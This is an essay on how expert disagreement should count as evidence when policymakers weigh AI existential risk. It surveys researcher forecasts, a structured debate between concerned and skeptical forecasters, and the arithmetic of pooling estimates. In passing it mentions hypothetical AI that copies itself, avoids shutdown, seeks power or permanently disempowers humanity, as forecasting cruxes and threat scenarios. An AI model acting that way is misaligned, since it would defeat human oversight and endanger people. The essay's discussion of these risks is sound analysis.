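# Expert disagreement as higher-order evidence in decisions about AI risk

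## What disagreement among experts is evidence of

People who study artificial intelligence disagree about how likely it is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Governments have to make AI policy while that disagreement lasts. Suppose a minister consults two competent researchers who know the field. One puts the chance of such a catastrophe this century at 20%, and the other puts it near 0.1%. The minister has learned that two qualified people differ by a factor of about two hundred. What she should conclude from their disagreement, beyond what they tell her about AI, is a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and reasonable belief.

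The two numbers are credences, which are degrees of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain is a little more likely than not might have a credence of 0.6 in rain. Both researchers think the catastrophe will probably not happen, so they would give the minister the same answer to a yes-or-no question. They disagree only in the wider sense that they have different levels of confidence in the same claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) concedes that this use of the word is slightly artificial. But this wider sense is the one that matters for policy, since few people would treat a one-in-five chance of disaster like a one-in-a-thousand chance.

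First-order evidence bears directly on a question. A fuel gauge reading, for example, is first-order evidence about whether a car will reach the next town. Higher-order evidence concerns how well someone has judged the first-order evidence, and it bears on the question only through that. If the driver worked out the distance in her head after three hours' sleep, her tiredness is higher-order evidence about her answer. Whiting, in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, connects the distinction to the fact that people can go wrong by lacking information or by mishandling the information they have.

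The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* sets out a starker case, the one philosophers usually argue about. Aisha, alone in a small unpressurized plane, reasons correctly from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving the pilot feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do such calculations at that altitude get the right answer only half the time. Her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, but most people still think it would be reckless of her to head out over the Pacific.

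Another person's opinion, like the altitude, can give someone reason to doubt their own reasoning. This is clearest when the other person is an epistemic peer, someone who has the same evidence and is equally likely to judge it correctly. Matheson, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. Friends at a restaurant agree to split the bill evenly with a 20 percent tip. Two of them work out the shares in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic, each should become less sure. They may even suspend judgment until they have checked, neither believing nor disbelieving that the share is $43. In terms of credences, suspending judgment means declining to adopt one number, as people do when asked how likely a train is to be late on a line they know nothing about.

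### How a disagreement casts doubt on a belief

The philosophers Chen and Worsnip reconstruct the reasoning behind that loss of confidence in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, which has the same title as Matheson's essay. Their reconstruction applies to the researcher at 20% as follows.

1. Two people with the same evidence who both reason properly from it will reach the same credence.
2. My colleague and I have reached different credences.
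3. So either our evidence differs, or at least one of us has reasoned badly.
4. Our evidence does not differ.
5. My colleague is no more likely to have reasoned badly than I am.
6. So the chance that I have reasoned badly is at least 50%.

If the researcher's chance of having erred is *a* and her colleague's is *b*, then *a* + *b* is at least 1, because at least one of them has erred. Since *b* is no greater than *a*, *a* is at least one half. It can be higher, because both may have erred. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on disagreement gives the example of two students, Janice and Danny, who often get different answers to their math homework. When they disagree, each is right 40% of the time, and both are wrong the remaining 20%. On learning of a new disagreement, each should therefore think there is a 60% chance that their own answer is wrong.

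Step 1 applies the Uniqueness thesis, which holds that a body of evidence supports only one attitude toward a claim. Many philosophers reject this thesis. It is demanding when applied to credences, since it implies that the present evidence about AI supports only one probability of catastrophe. But the researcher needs only the weaker claim that no body of evidence makes both 20% and 0.1% reasonable, and a person who thinks 15% and 20% are equally defensible can accept that. Matheson adds that a disagreement would be informative even if Uniqueness were false, because it could be a sign that the shared evidence supports more than one attitude.

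Step 4 is doubtful for AI because a researcher who has spent ten years improving image recognition has probably not read the same papers as one who has spent ten years on AI safety. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested AI experts on their familiarity with safety research.

Step 5 is ambiguous, because someone can be my peer before I hear her answer and not afterward. I may think that Taylor is as likely as I am to judge correctly whether the planet is warming, and also that if she denies it, there is a 95% chance that she is the one who is wrong. Similarly, the researcher at 20% could respect her colleague's judgment in general and still hold that anyone who arrives at 0.1% has probably missed something. Danny cannot say this about Janice, because the record of their past disagreements is evidence against it. AI researchers have no such record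 for existential catastrophe, which has never happened, so neither researcher has comparable evidence for or against no longer treating the other as a peer.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that 20% is too high. Philosophers distinguish evidence that a belief is false from evidence that undercuts it by showing that its grounds are no good. Someone who sees a red wall and then learns that a red lamp is shining on it loses her reason to think the wall is red, but gains no reason to think it is white. Chen and Worsnip argue that disagreement works in a similar way when it acts as higher-order evidence. People who misjudge evidence can err in either direction, so learning that someone has misjudged it does not show whether her estimate is too high or too low. The researcher at 0.1% therefore has as much reason to doubt her estimate as her colleague has to doubt his or hers. Several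 philosophers have pointed out that the comparison with the lamp is imperfect, because the observer's belief about the wall was reasonable until she heard about the lamp, whereas the researcher now has reason to suspect that her belief was never reasonable.

A colleague's opinion also counts in a simpler way, which does push an estimate up or down. In general, a reliable person's belief is some evidence that what she believes is true. Chen and Worsnip see no reason why this should stop holding merely because the listener already has a view. The colleague's 0.1% is ordinary testimony that the risk is small, so it gives the first researcher reason to lower her 20%, and her 20% gives him reason to raise his figure. This doesn't depend on Uniqueness or on the two being peers. They may have different evidence and unequal skill, so long as each has reason to think the other generally reliable.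 Some philosophers class all testimony as higher-order evidence because it points to evidence the speaker has. Chen and Worsnip class it as first-order, like the reading of a good instrument, and that seems the better choice here because it separates two effects that work differently.

Some philosophers deny that higher-order evidence should change anyone's opinion on the original question. Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, argues that mistakes about what rationality requires are themselves failures of rationality. It follows that whichever peer judged the shared evidence correctly to begin with should keep her view. Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that if evidence of faulty thinking can always defeat a belief, it can also defeat the rule for forming beliefs in response to such evidence. A further rule is then needed, and the series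 has no obvious end. She concludes that a belief can be rational despite strong evidence that it is not, though she still calls people who ignore such evidence unreasonable. Brian Weatherson likewise allows that it can be rational to hold a belief while believing that holding it is irrational.

These positions have awkward consequences. Whiting describes a detective who believes the butler is innocent, and so decides to let him go, but also believes that this belief is irrational, and so advises his colleagues to stop the release. Other philosophers have attacked the arguments directly. *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) rejects Titelbaum's thesis, and Conee (2021), in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, holds that Lasonen-Aarnio's argument rests on an unjustifiable assumption. The dispute remains open, but it matters less than one might expect, because even if the deniers are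 right, a colleague's opinion is still testimony. And Titelbaum's advice helps only someone who can tell which researcher judged the evidence correctly, which the minister cannot do.

### What changes for an outsider

Whether a fact is higher-order evidence depends on whose reasoning is in question. Aisha's altitude gives her a reason to doubt her calculation, but it gives no such reason to a person on the ground who works from the same gauges and maps. The two AI researchers are in Aisha's position. Each has studied the evidence and formed a view that the other's view calls into question, so their disagreement is higher-order evidence for them in the strict sense.

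The minister has conflicting testimony from two apparently reliable people, one reporting a substantial risk and the other a tiny one. She has not weighed the papers and formed a credence of her own, so the disagreement has no worked-out view to undercut. The six steps above do not apply to her because they end in a conclusion about the reasoning of someone who has reasoned about the matter.

Facts about the witnesses still matter to her. If the person on the ground could not see the gauges and had only Aisha's word over the radio, the altitude would matter a great deal to him. In Matheson's example, a person hears from a reliable source that butter is healthier than margarine, then learns that the source has a financial interest in butter. A minister can likewise ask whether a researcher has a stake in the answer, such as a job at an AI company or a career that depends on warning against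 AI.

The minister should ask whether the witnesses are reliable, not whether they are rational. Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, illustrates the difference with a student who trusts a textbook that, unknown to him, is full of fabrications. His beliefs are rational but mostly wrong. A person who believes everything in an apparent crackpot's book of predictions is irrational, but will be mostly right if the crackpot really can see the future. Chen and Worsnip's argument concerns rationality, but the minister wants the right number, even if the person who gives it to her reasoned badly.

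The minister should listen to the arguments, but judging them herself may not avoid the problem, because the arguments that reach her have already been selected. Dorst observes that people repeat good arguments because they are good and bad ones because they seem good. In his toy model, a person who hears a good argument should be 80% confident that it is good, while a person who hears a bad one should be only 60% confident that it is bad. The numbers are invented, but the asymmetry is plausible, and it gives an outsider reason to put some weight on what the experts conclude as well as on how convincing they sound.

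She can also learn about the evidence itself from the disagreement. When evidence is plentiful and clear, competent people who study it tend to reach similar conclusions. A two-hundredfold gap suggests that the evidence leaves much to individual judgment. Independent support for this reading comes from *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Lohn reports that there is little empirical evidence for assessing catastrophic risks from AI, and that experts often fall back on their best guesses.

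However, experts can disagree even when the evidence is strong. Matheson imagines a graduate student who sends a complicated logical proof to several professors. Half reply that it is sound and half that it is not, and none of them explains why. The proof is in fact sound, so the evidence could hardly be stronger, but the student cannot rely on it until she learns more. Experts on AI risk might disagree because they have read different things, in which case it would help to have them share what they know. Or one of them might be reasoning badly, and the minister would want to find out which. If the evidence really is thin, neither remedy will bring their estimates together. The minister cannot tell from the estimates alone which of these situations she is in.

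### What to believe and what to do

The minister must also decide what to do, and has fewer options there than in deciding what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor, Laksha, who must either operate on a patient or continue with medication. Her colleagues lean different ways, but all agree that it is a close call. Laksha should probably suspend judgment about which treatment is better, but she cannot avoid choosing one, because the patient goes without surgery while she deliberates. A minister who puts off a decision about AI until the experts agree is likewise choosing to leave the law as it stands.

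One can always restate a disagreement about action as a disagreement about belief, by asking whether the claim "we should do this" is true, but someone still has to act. People can also hold different beliefs about a risk and agree on what to do, or hold the same belief and disagree on what to do. Researchers who put the risk at 20% and at 0.1% might both want the same safety test if it were cheap enough, and two researchers who agreed on 5% might disagree about whether to halt development.

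The minister has four main options. She can average the experts' estimates, which draws on conciliationism, the view that someone who learns that a peer disagrees must move toward the peer's opinion. (The rival steadfast view lets a person keep a well-supported opinion.) She can suspend judgment and not adopt any single number for the risk. She can defer to one camp, if she has grounds to think its members are better judges. Or she can take precautions, on the principle that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay guarding against serious harm. Precaution leaves her credence open, so she could combine it with any of the other three.

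## How far AI researchers disagree about catastrophic risk

The minister's two researchers, at 20% and 0.1%, closely resemble two groups in a 2023 experiment. One group put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at about 20% and the other put it near 0.1%, and they spent eight weeks together trying to work out why they differed. The organizers chose them because they disagreed, so their estimates show how wide the gap can be but not how many experts hold each view. Surveys give a better idea of that, though their results depend heavily on who answered and how the question was worded.

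### Surveys of AI researchers

The most widely quoted survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. They asked 1,321 of them, chosen at random, for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Kauk's (2026) reanalysis, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90% of these answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

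The respondents were more divided than the median suggests. At least half of them answered 5% or less, but 47% answered 10% or more, so hardly anyone was in between. A politician could correctly cite the survey for either "a 5% risk" or "nearly half of AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance".

The remaining respondents got one of two variants of the question. One asked about the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems," and its median was 10%. That makes no sense as a collective judgment, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than the outcome itself. A smaller survey in 2022 produced the same inconsistency. Perhaps naming a cause makes the event easier to imagine. The other variant added a limit of 100 years. Its median was again 5%, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives its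 mean as 14.4%.

All respondents also had to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. The median for the worst category was 5% and the mean was 9%. The question told respondents to assume that such machines will exist, which should raise the figure, but requiring the answers to total 100% may have lowered it. Estimates of timing also varied with the question format. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put a 50% chance of such machines 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

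Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism that the survey's framing promotes the idea of existential risk. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs the survey, replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge that worried people inflated the median, but it is less reassuring about the median's value as evidence, since some respondents could not remember ever having thought about the subject.

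One experiment suggests that the format of the question alone could greatly change the estimates. Researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X." Their extinction estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those given in the usual format. AI Impacts points out that nobody seems to have repeated the result, and that a researcher who meant 0.0001% would more naturally round to 0% or 1% than to 5%. The rounding argument seems right for the median, but it doesn't explain what the many answers of 0% and 1% meant.

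AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and described its results as forthcoming. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a separate survey of more than 4,000 researchers, which included an open question about what worried them most. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from the answers that existential threat is not their main concern. This is compatible with the 2023 results, because a researcher can put the probability of extinction at 5% and worry more about something more likely, such as disinformation. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35% had said that slower progress would make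 them most optimistic. The two questions differ too much to establish a trend, and neither measures how likely researchers think a catastrophe is.

### Panels and selected groups

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues give the medians as 0.38% for the 88 superforecasters, 3% for the AI experts and 4.75% for 15 specialists in existential risk. There were so few AI experts that the 95% confidence interval for their median ran from 0.49% to 10%. Individual answers differed much more than the medians did, with the middle 90% running from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

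The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public in successive waves. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and defines a catastrophe as AI directly killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panelists gave separate forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert put the chance of catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, and the median forecasts for the same years were 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute's summary does not report how much experts' forecasts varied within each scenario. The fivefold difference between the scenarios by 2100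 suggests that experts who seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is may partly disagree about how fast it will improve.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures from 272 experts questioned in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and can revise their own over several rounds. If organizations and governments carried on as usual, the experts' mean estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm within five years was 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities alone, and more than 10% for 18 of the 24 risks they rated. However, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilization, so a very expensive cyberattack would qualify. The published interval of 16.9% to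 26.4% around the 21.5% shows how precisely the study measured the mean, not how far the experts disagreed.

Who answers a survey matters as much as how it defines the risk. In February 2026, 59 people attending a private meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100." The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The high median is unsurprising, because people who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it. But even within the concerned camp, the experts who give existential catastrophe from AI a substantial chance this century, estimates can differ by a factor of 19. Respondents also interpreted the question differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment,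 which that person thought might not make the future bad. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a still more self-selected group, the audience of an event at Harvard University, whose median answer to an adapted version of the 2023 question was about 50%.

Individual researchers' public statements are even harder to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. Klainerman (2026) notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone could consistently accept both figures, since the second is conditional.

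| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Central answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | None | 5% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| LEAP experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
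| Delphi panel, 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or similar, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% (median) |

The tournament's groups answered the same question, so the eightfold difference between superforecasters and AI experts is a real disagreement. The hundred-year version of the 2023 survey's question is close to the tournament's, but it also counts disempowerment. LEAP's question covers a disaster that killed a billion people, even if it was not an existential catastrophe, but leaves out a bloodless and permanent AI takeover, which the 2023 survey would count. The safety leaders' question did not mention AI. The Delphi figures are about a different subject, and it is a mistake to treat 21.5% and 0.38% as rival estimates of one risk.

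A minister who asked chatbots instead would find their answers close to a consensus. Kauk asked 241 language models the general 2023 question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks their answers probably reflect what people have written, including published polls.

### The adversarial collaboration

None of these surveys can show whether the disagreement would persist after a long discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a structured debate that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 to find out. The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about existential catastrophe from AI and 11 skeptics who gave it a very small chance. The concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.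 Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Over the project, the median skeptic's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%. The ratio between the two estimates fell from 250 to about 170. Many participants did not attribute the changes in their forecasts to the arguments.

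Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement. The institute found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. But a reader commenting on the institute's summary noticed that the skeptics left out the concerned group's first point when describing its position. That point was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

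The participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change the mind of at least one side, and concentrated on those that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics said that a real demonstration would persuade them more than theory had, and the concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without one. Yet the institute expected one of its top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair of participants.

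An example with invented numbers shows why a single question does so little to bring forecasters closer together. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is a 25% chance that testers will find these capabilities. She would raise her estimate to 26% if they did and lower it to 18% if they did not. By her own probabilities, her estimate after the tests should average 20%, because if she expected it to fall, she ought to lower it now. A skeptic who sees only a 10% chance of the finding expects her estimate to average 18.8%. If they agreed about how the tests would turn out, neither could expect the results to bring them closer. They might still learn a great deal from the tests, but their disagreement would be about something the tests do not measure.

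The two groups also differed in what would change their minds. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The skeptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability, which take up much of the public argument, were weak cruxes for both groups. One strong crux for both was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Participants treated other people's opinions as evidence, even though two months of hearing the opposing group's opinions had barely changed their own.

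### What the camps agree on, and what remains

The camps came much closer together when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The median skeptic saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant saw a 40% chance. Both groups also expected AI that outperforms humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The median skeptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. Many skeptics called their own estimates of existential risk worryingly high. The LEAP superforecasters of 2026 were slightly more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters, putting the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 70%, against the experts' 62%.

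So the skeptics mostly disagree with the concerned participants about how fast AI will advance. They do not think that AI will stay weak or harmless. The median concerned participant said that AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic said 2450. Agreement about the thousand-year risk is of limited use to a minister, because a minister has much more time to act if the skeptics are right.

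The institute traces the gap between the camps' estimates for this century to four differences in expectations: how soon AI will far surpass humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond. Present facts only loosely constrain these forecasts. Four moderate differences can combine into a very large one. If a catastrophe requires four conditions and a forecaster gives each a two-in-three chance, assuming the ones before it hold, the overall probability is (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. If she gives each a one-in-five chance, it is 0.16%. But if *survival* requires four things to go right, even someone who gives each a 95% chance faces a 19% risk of catastrophe.

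The calculation that seems natural to a person depends on what they consider the normal course of events. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity an extraordinary claim that needs every step of its argument to hold. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents, which makes humanity's survival the outcome that needs explaining. The concerned group was also more willing to predict the future using theoretical arguments with several steps, a method the skeptics tended to distrust.

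Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret that last difference. One suggested that it may come from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain at length why history is a poor guide. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. A third asked whether the concerned also trust such arguments on other subjects, since trusting them only about AI would look like special pleading. The institute lists as an open question whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast better or worse. It also notes that being right about AI in 2030, when most of the project's short-term questions resolve, may not show who is right about 2100.

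## The case for averaging the experts

The philosophical support for averaging comes from conciliationism. In its standard example, two friends split a restaurant bill, and one works out $43 each while the other works out $45. In Christensen's (2007) version, from *Epistemology of Disagreement*, the friends have split many bills before and have been right equally often when they disagreed. Neither is tired, has drunk more wine than the other, or felt unusually sure of this sum. Christensen concludes that each should now find $43 and $45 about equally likely. He also considers two weather forecasters with equally good records who study the same data and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%. He thinks they should move toward each other too, even though they couldn't settle their dispute with a calculator.

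If Christensen is right, neither forecaster can keep their own estimate while accepting that the other's is equally reasonable. He imagines two doctors who have discussed a patient's case as fully as anyone could. The first gives theory A a credence of 65% and theory B 35%, and the second has the figures reversed, because one cares more about simplicity and the other about fit with the data. If theory A is true, the patient needs an excruciatingly painful treatment. Christensen thinks the first doctor cannot order it while admitting that the evidence supports his colleague's view just as well as his own, and must either think that she has weighed the evidence wrongly or move his credences toward hers.

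Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that a peer's opinion deserves the same weight as one's own. Suppose two equally good judges of horse races watch many races without learning the official results, and whenever they disagree, one of them can reasonably be 70% confident that she is right. After a hundred disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about seventy and would conclude that she was the better judge. But she has learned only that they disagree, which is no evidence that she is better. The same argument applies to any confidence above 50%.

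On Elga's equal weight view, someone who discovers that she disagrees with a friend should ask how likely she would have thought she was to be right, before she worked through the question, supposing that they would disagree in these circumstances. If she calculates that each share of a modest dinner is $28 and her friend says $280, she may dismiss his answer, because she would have said in advance that an answer that struck her as insane was probably wrong. But she may not appeal to the disputed calculation itself. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, calls this restriction Independence. It requires a person to judge the credentials of someone else's belief without relying on her own reasoning about the same question. Without some such rule, an amateur could dismiss a whole profession because its members deny something he believes.

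Independence gives AI researchers less reason to compromise than one might expect. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Ann already thinks Beth is wrong about whether humans have souls and about the place of rights in ethics, so even when she sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she does not regard Beth as a peer on the subject. The two camps in the AI debate likewise disagree about related questions, such as how soon AI will surpass humans and how often it will develop dangerous goals. A concerned researcher who sets aside her own estimate of catastrophe can still expect the skeptic to be wrong, and he can expect the same of her. The minister has no settled view on the related questions either, so she cannot discount an expert on those grounds. If nothing in the experts' training, effort or record favors one of them, she has no basis for giving either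 one more weight.

### What equal weight leaves out

Defenders of the rival steadfast view differ over why a person may keep her opinion when her peers disagree. Some would give her own judgment extra weight because it is hers, and others would do so only if it is correct. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view but also thinks the second position goes too far.

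Kelly's case against equal weight begins with two peers whose shared evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. One reads the evidence correctly, but the other misreads it and arrives at 0.8. If they split the difference, both end at 0.5, as though the evidence stopped mattering once they had formed opinions about it. In another case, the evidence supports 0.3, but the peers misjudge it at 0.7 and 0.9 and then settle on 0.8. Kelly finds it incredible that two people could make a baseless opinion reasonable by discovering that they share it.

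Kelly argues against ignoring peers altogether by imagining a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to her colleagues one at a time. Each independently declares it unsound. The proof is sound, but she should still become less confident, because she cannot be certain that the mistake is theirs. On Kelly's total evidence view, a reasonable credence depends on both the original evidence and what people have concluded from it. Strong evidence such as a proof can outweigh one peer's doubt, but as the number of independent peers grows, their opinions eventually outweigh the proof.

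Christensen replies that conciliationism describes how to respond to one piece of evidence, the peer's dissent, and is not meant to correct earlier mistakes. The two people who settle on 0.8 have responded properly to each other, yet their belief is still unreasonable because they misjudged their original evidence. This answers Kelly's charge, but it also means that splitting the difference does not guarantee a reasonable estimate, even between honest and capable people.

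Kelly's objection has much less force against a minister. Kelly grants that someone who has no access to the evidence, and knows only that two equally well-informed people hold credences of 0.2 and 0.8, can do no better than 0.5. He thinks people who can assess the evidence should let it count, and Christensen agrees. For example, an onlooker who could see for herself that the evidence supported 0.2 should end up somewhere below 0.5.

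### Whether conciliationism undermines itself

Weatherson points out that able philosophers reject the equal weight view itself, so its defenders seem bound to lose confidence in it. *Epistemic Modesty Defended* (Christensen 2013) gives the example of Connie, who is 99% confident of conciliationism until she meets Steadman, an equally good philosopher who is just as confident of the steadfast view. Connie conciliates and drops to about 50%. But she now thinks there is an even chance that she should have ignored Steadman, so she moves back up to about 75%. That makes conciliation look more likely to be right, so she comes down to about 62%. The adjustments eventually settle near two-thirds, for the strange reason that trusting conciliationism more gives Connie more reason to distrust it.

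Elga had already raised a more serious version of the problem in 2010. A method that sometimes requires its followers to switch to another method can require two incompatible credences for the same claim. He wrote that "conciliatory views stand refuted" and proposed amending them so that people should conciliate about nearly everything except how to respond to disagreement. Christensen finds the exemption hard to accept because the reasoning that supports it is ordinary philosophy, which is highly fallible. A person who refused to doubt that reasoning would have to believe that she was unusually lucky or unusually gifted on this one subject. The philosopher Bryan Frances suggested following a conciliatory principle as a rule of thumb that is only close to the truth. Christensen replies that steadfast philosophers deny that it is even close.

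A better reply is that the objection applies to much more than averaging. Suppose someone thinks about a complicated question for ten minutes, then learns that many people, most of them smarter than she is, have studied it at length and independently reached the opposite answer. She should surely become less confident. But a principle requiring this can also be turned against itself, as can the principle that an exhausted and drugged doctor should doubt her diagnosis. Christensen concludes that ideals of rationality can conflict, so a person may have to violate one of them whatever she believes. He thinks this happens in a great many cases where someone reads the evidence correctly and then gets strong evidence of having made a mistake. He admits that this conclusion is uncomfortable, but it is easier to accept than the idea that the doctor may ignore her condition. And if the objection threatens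 every form of intellectual modesty, it gives the minister no special reason to avoid averaging.

### Three ways to combine two numbers

Even if the minister accepts equal weight, she still has to choose a formula for combining the experts' opinions. The philosophers' examples do not help her choose, because the opinions in them are usually equally far above and below 50%. For such pairs, including 20% and 80% or 45% and 55%, all three common formulas give 50%. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, found that the most obvious ways of making the view precise are untenable. *A Higher-Order Approach to Disagreement* (2017) defends a version that differs from splitting the difference in almost every case.

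At the end of their eight-week debate, the skeptical participants had a median estimate of 0.12% and the concerned participants had a median estimate of 20%. The simplest way to pool these is the plain average, also called linear pooling, which gives 10.06%.

The second formula takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* to 1 − *p*, so 20% is 1 to 4 and 0.12% is about 1 to 832. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so the averaged odds are 1 to √(4 × 832), or about 1 to 58, a probability of 1.70%.

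Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, defend a third method, which multiplies the odds without taking a root. It is meant for people who have gathered their evidence independently. If they also share some background knowledge, the product has to be divided by the odds they would have given on that knowledge alone:

combined odds = (first expert's odds × second expert's odds) ÷ shared starting odds

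If the shared starting credence is 50%, the starting odds are 1 to 1 and the result is about 1 to 3,329, or 0.03%. If the starting credence is 1%, the starting odds are 1 to 99 and the result is about 1 to 34, or 2.9%.

The highest of these answers is more than 300 times the lowest, partly because the plain average works with differences and the other two methods work with ratios. If the skeptic's estimate fell a thousandfold, from 0.12% to 0.00012%, the plain average would fall only from 10.06% to 10.00%, while the geometric mean would fall from 1.70% to about 0.05%.

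The rest of the difference comes from the methods' different assumptions about the experts' evidence. The plain average suits a case in which both experts have the same evidence and one of them has misread it. If the minister thinks 0.12% and 20% each have a 50% chance of being the right reading, her credence should be halfway between them. Easwaran and colleagues, who criticize linear averaging, handle shared evidence in a similar way. They apply their rule to the experts' opinions about what the evidence supports before working out the probability of the event. If the two AI experts were equally and almost completely sure of their readings, this procedure would also give about 10%.

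Multiplying the odds suits experts who have different evidence. Suppose two people toss the same coin 10 times each, and one sees 3 heads while the other sees 8. Someone with no prior view of the coin's bias who heard only their resulting opinions could multiply them and reach the opinion that 11 heads in 20 tosses would support. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that multiplying opinions about objective chances in effect adds one person's evidence to another's, and that laypeople can sometimes use this method to resolve disagreements between experts.

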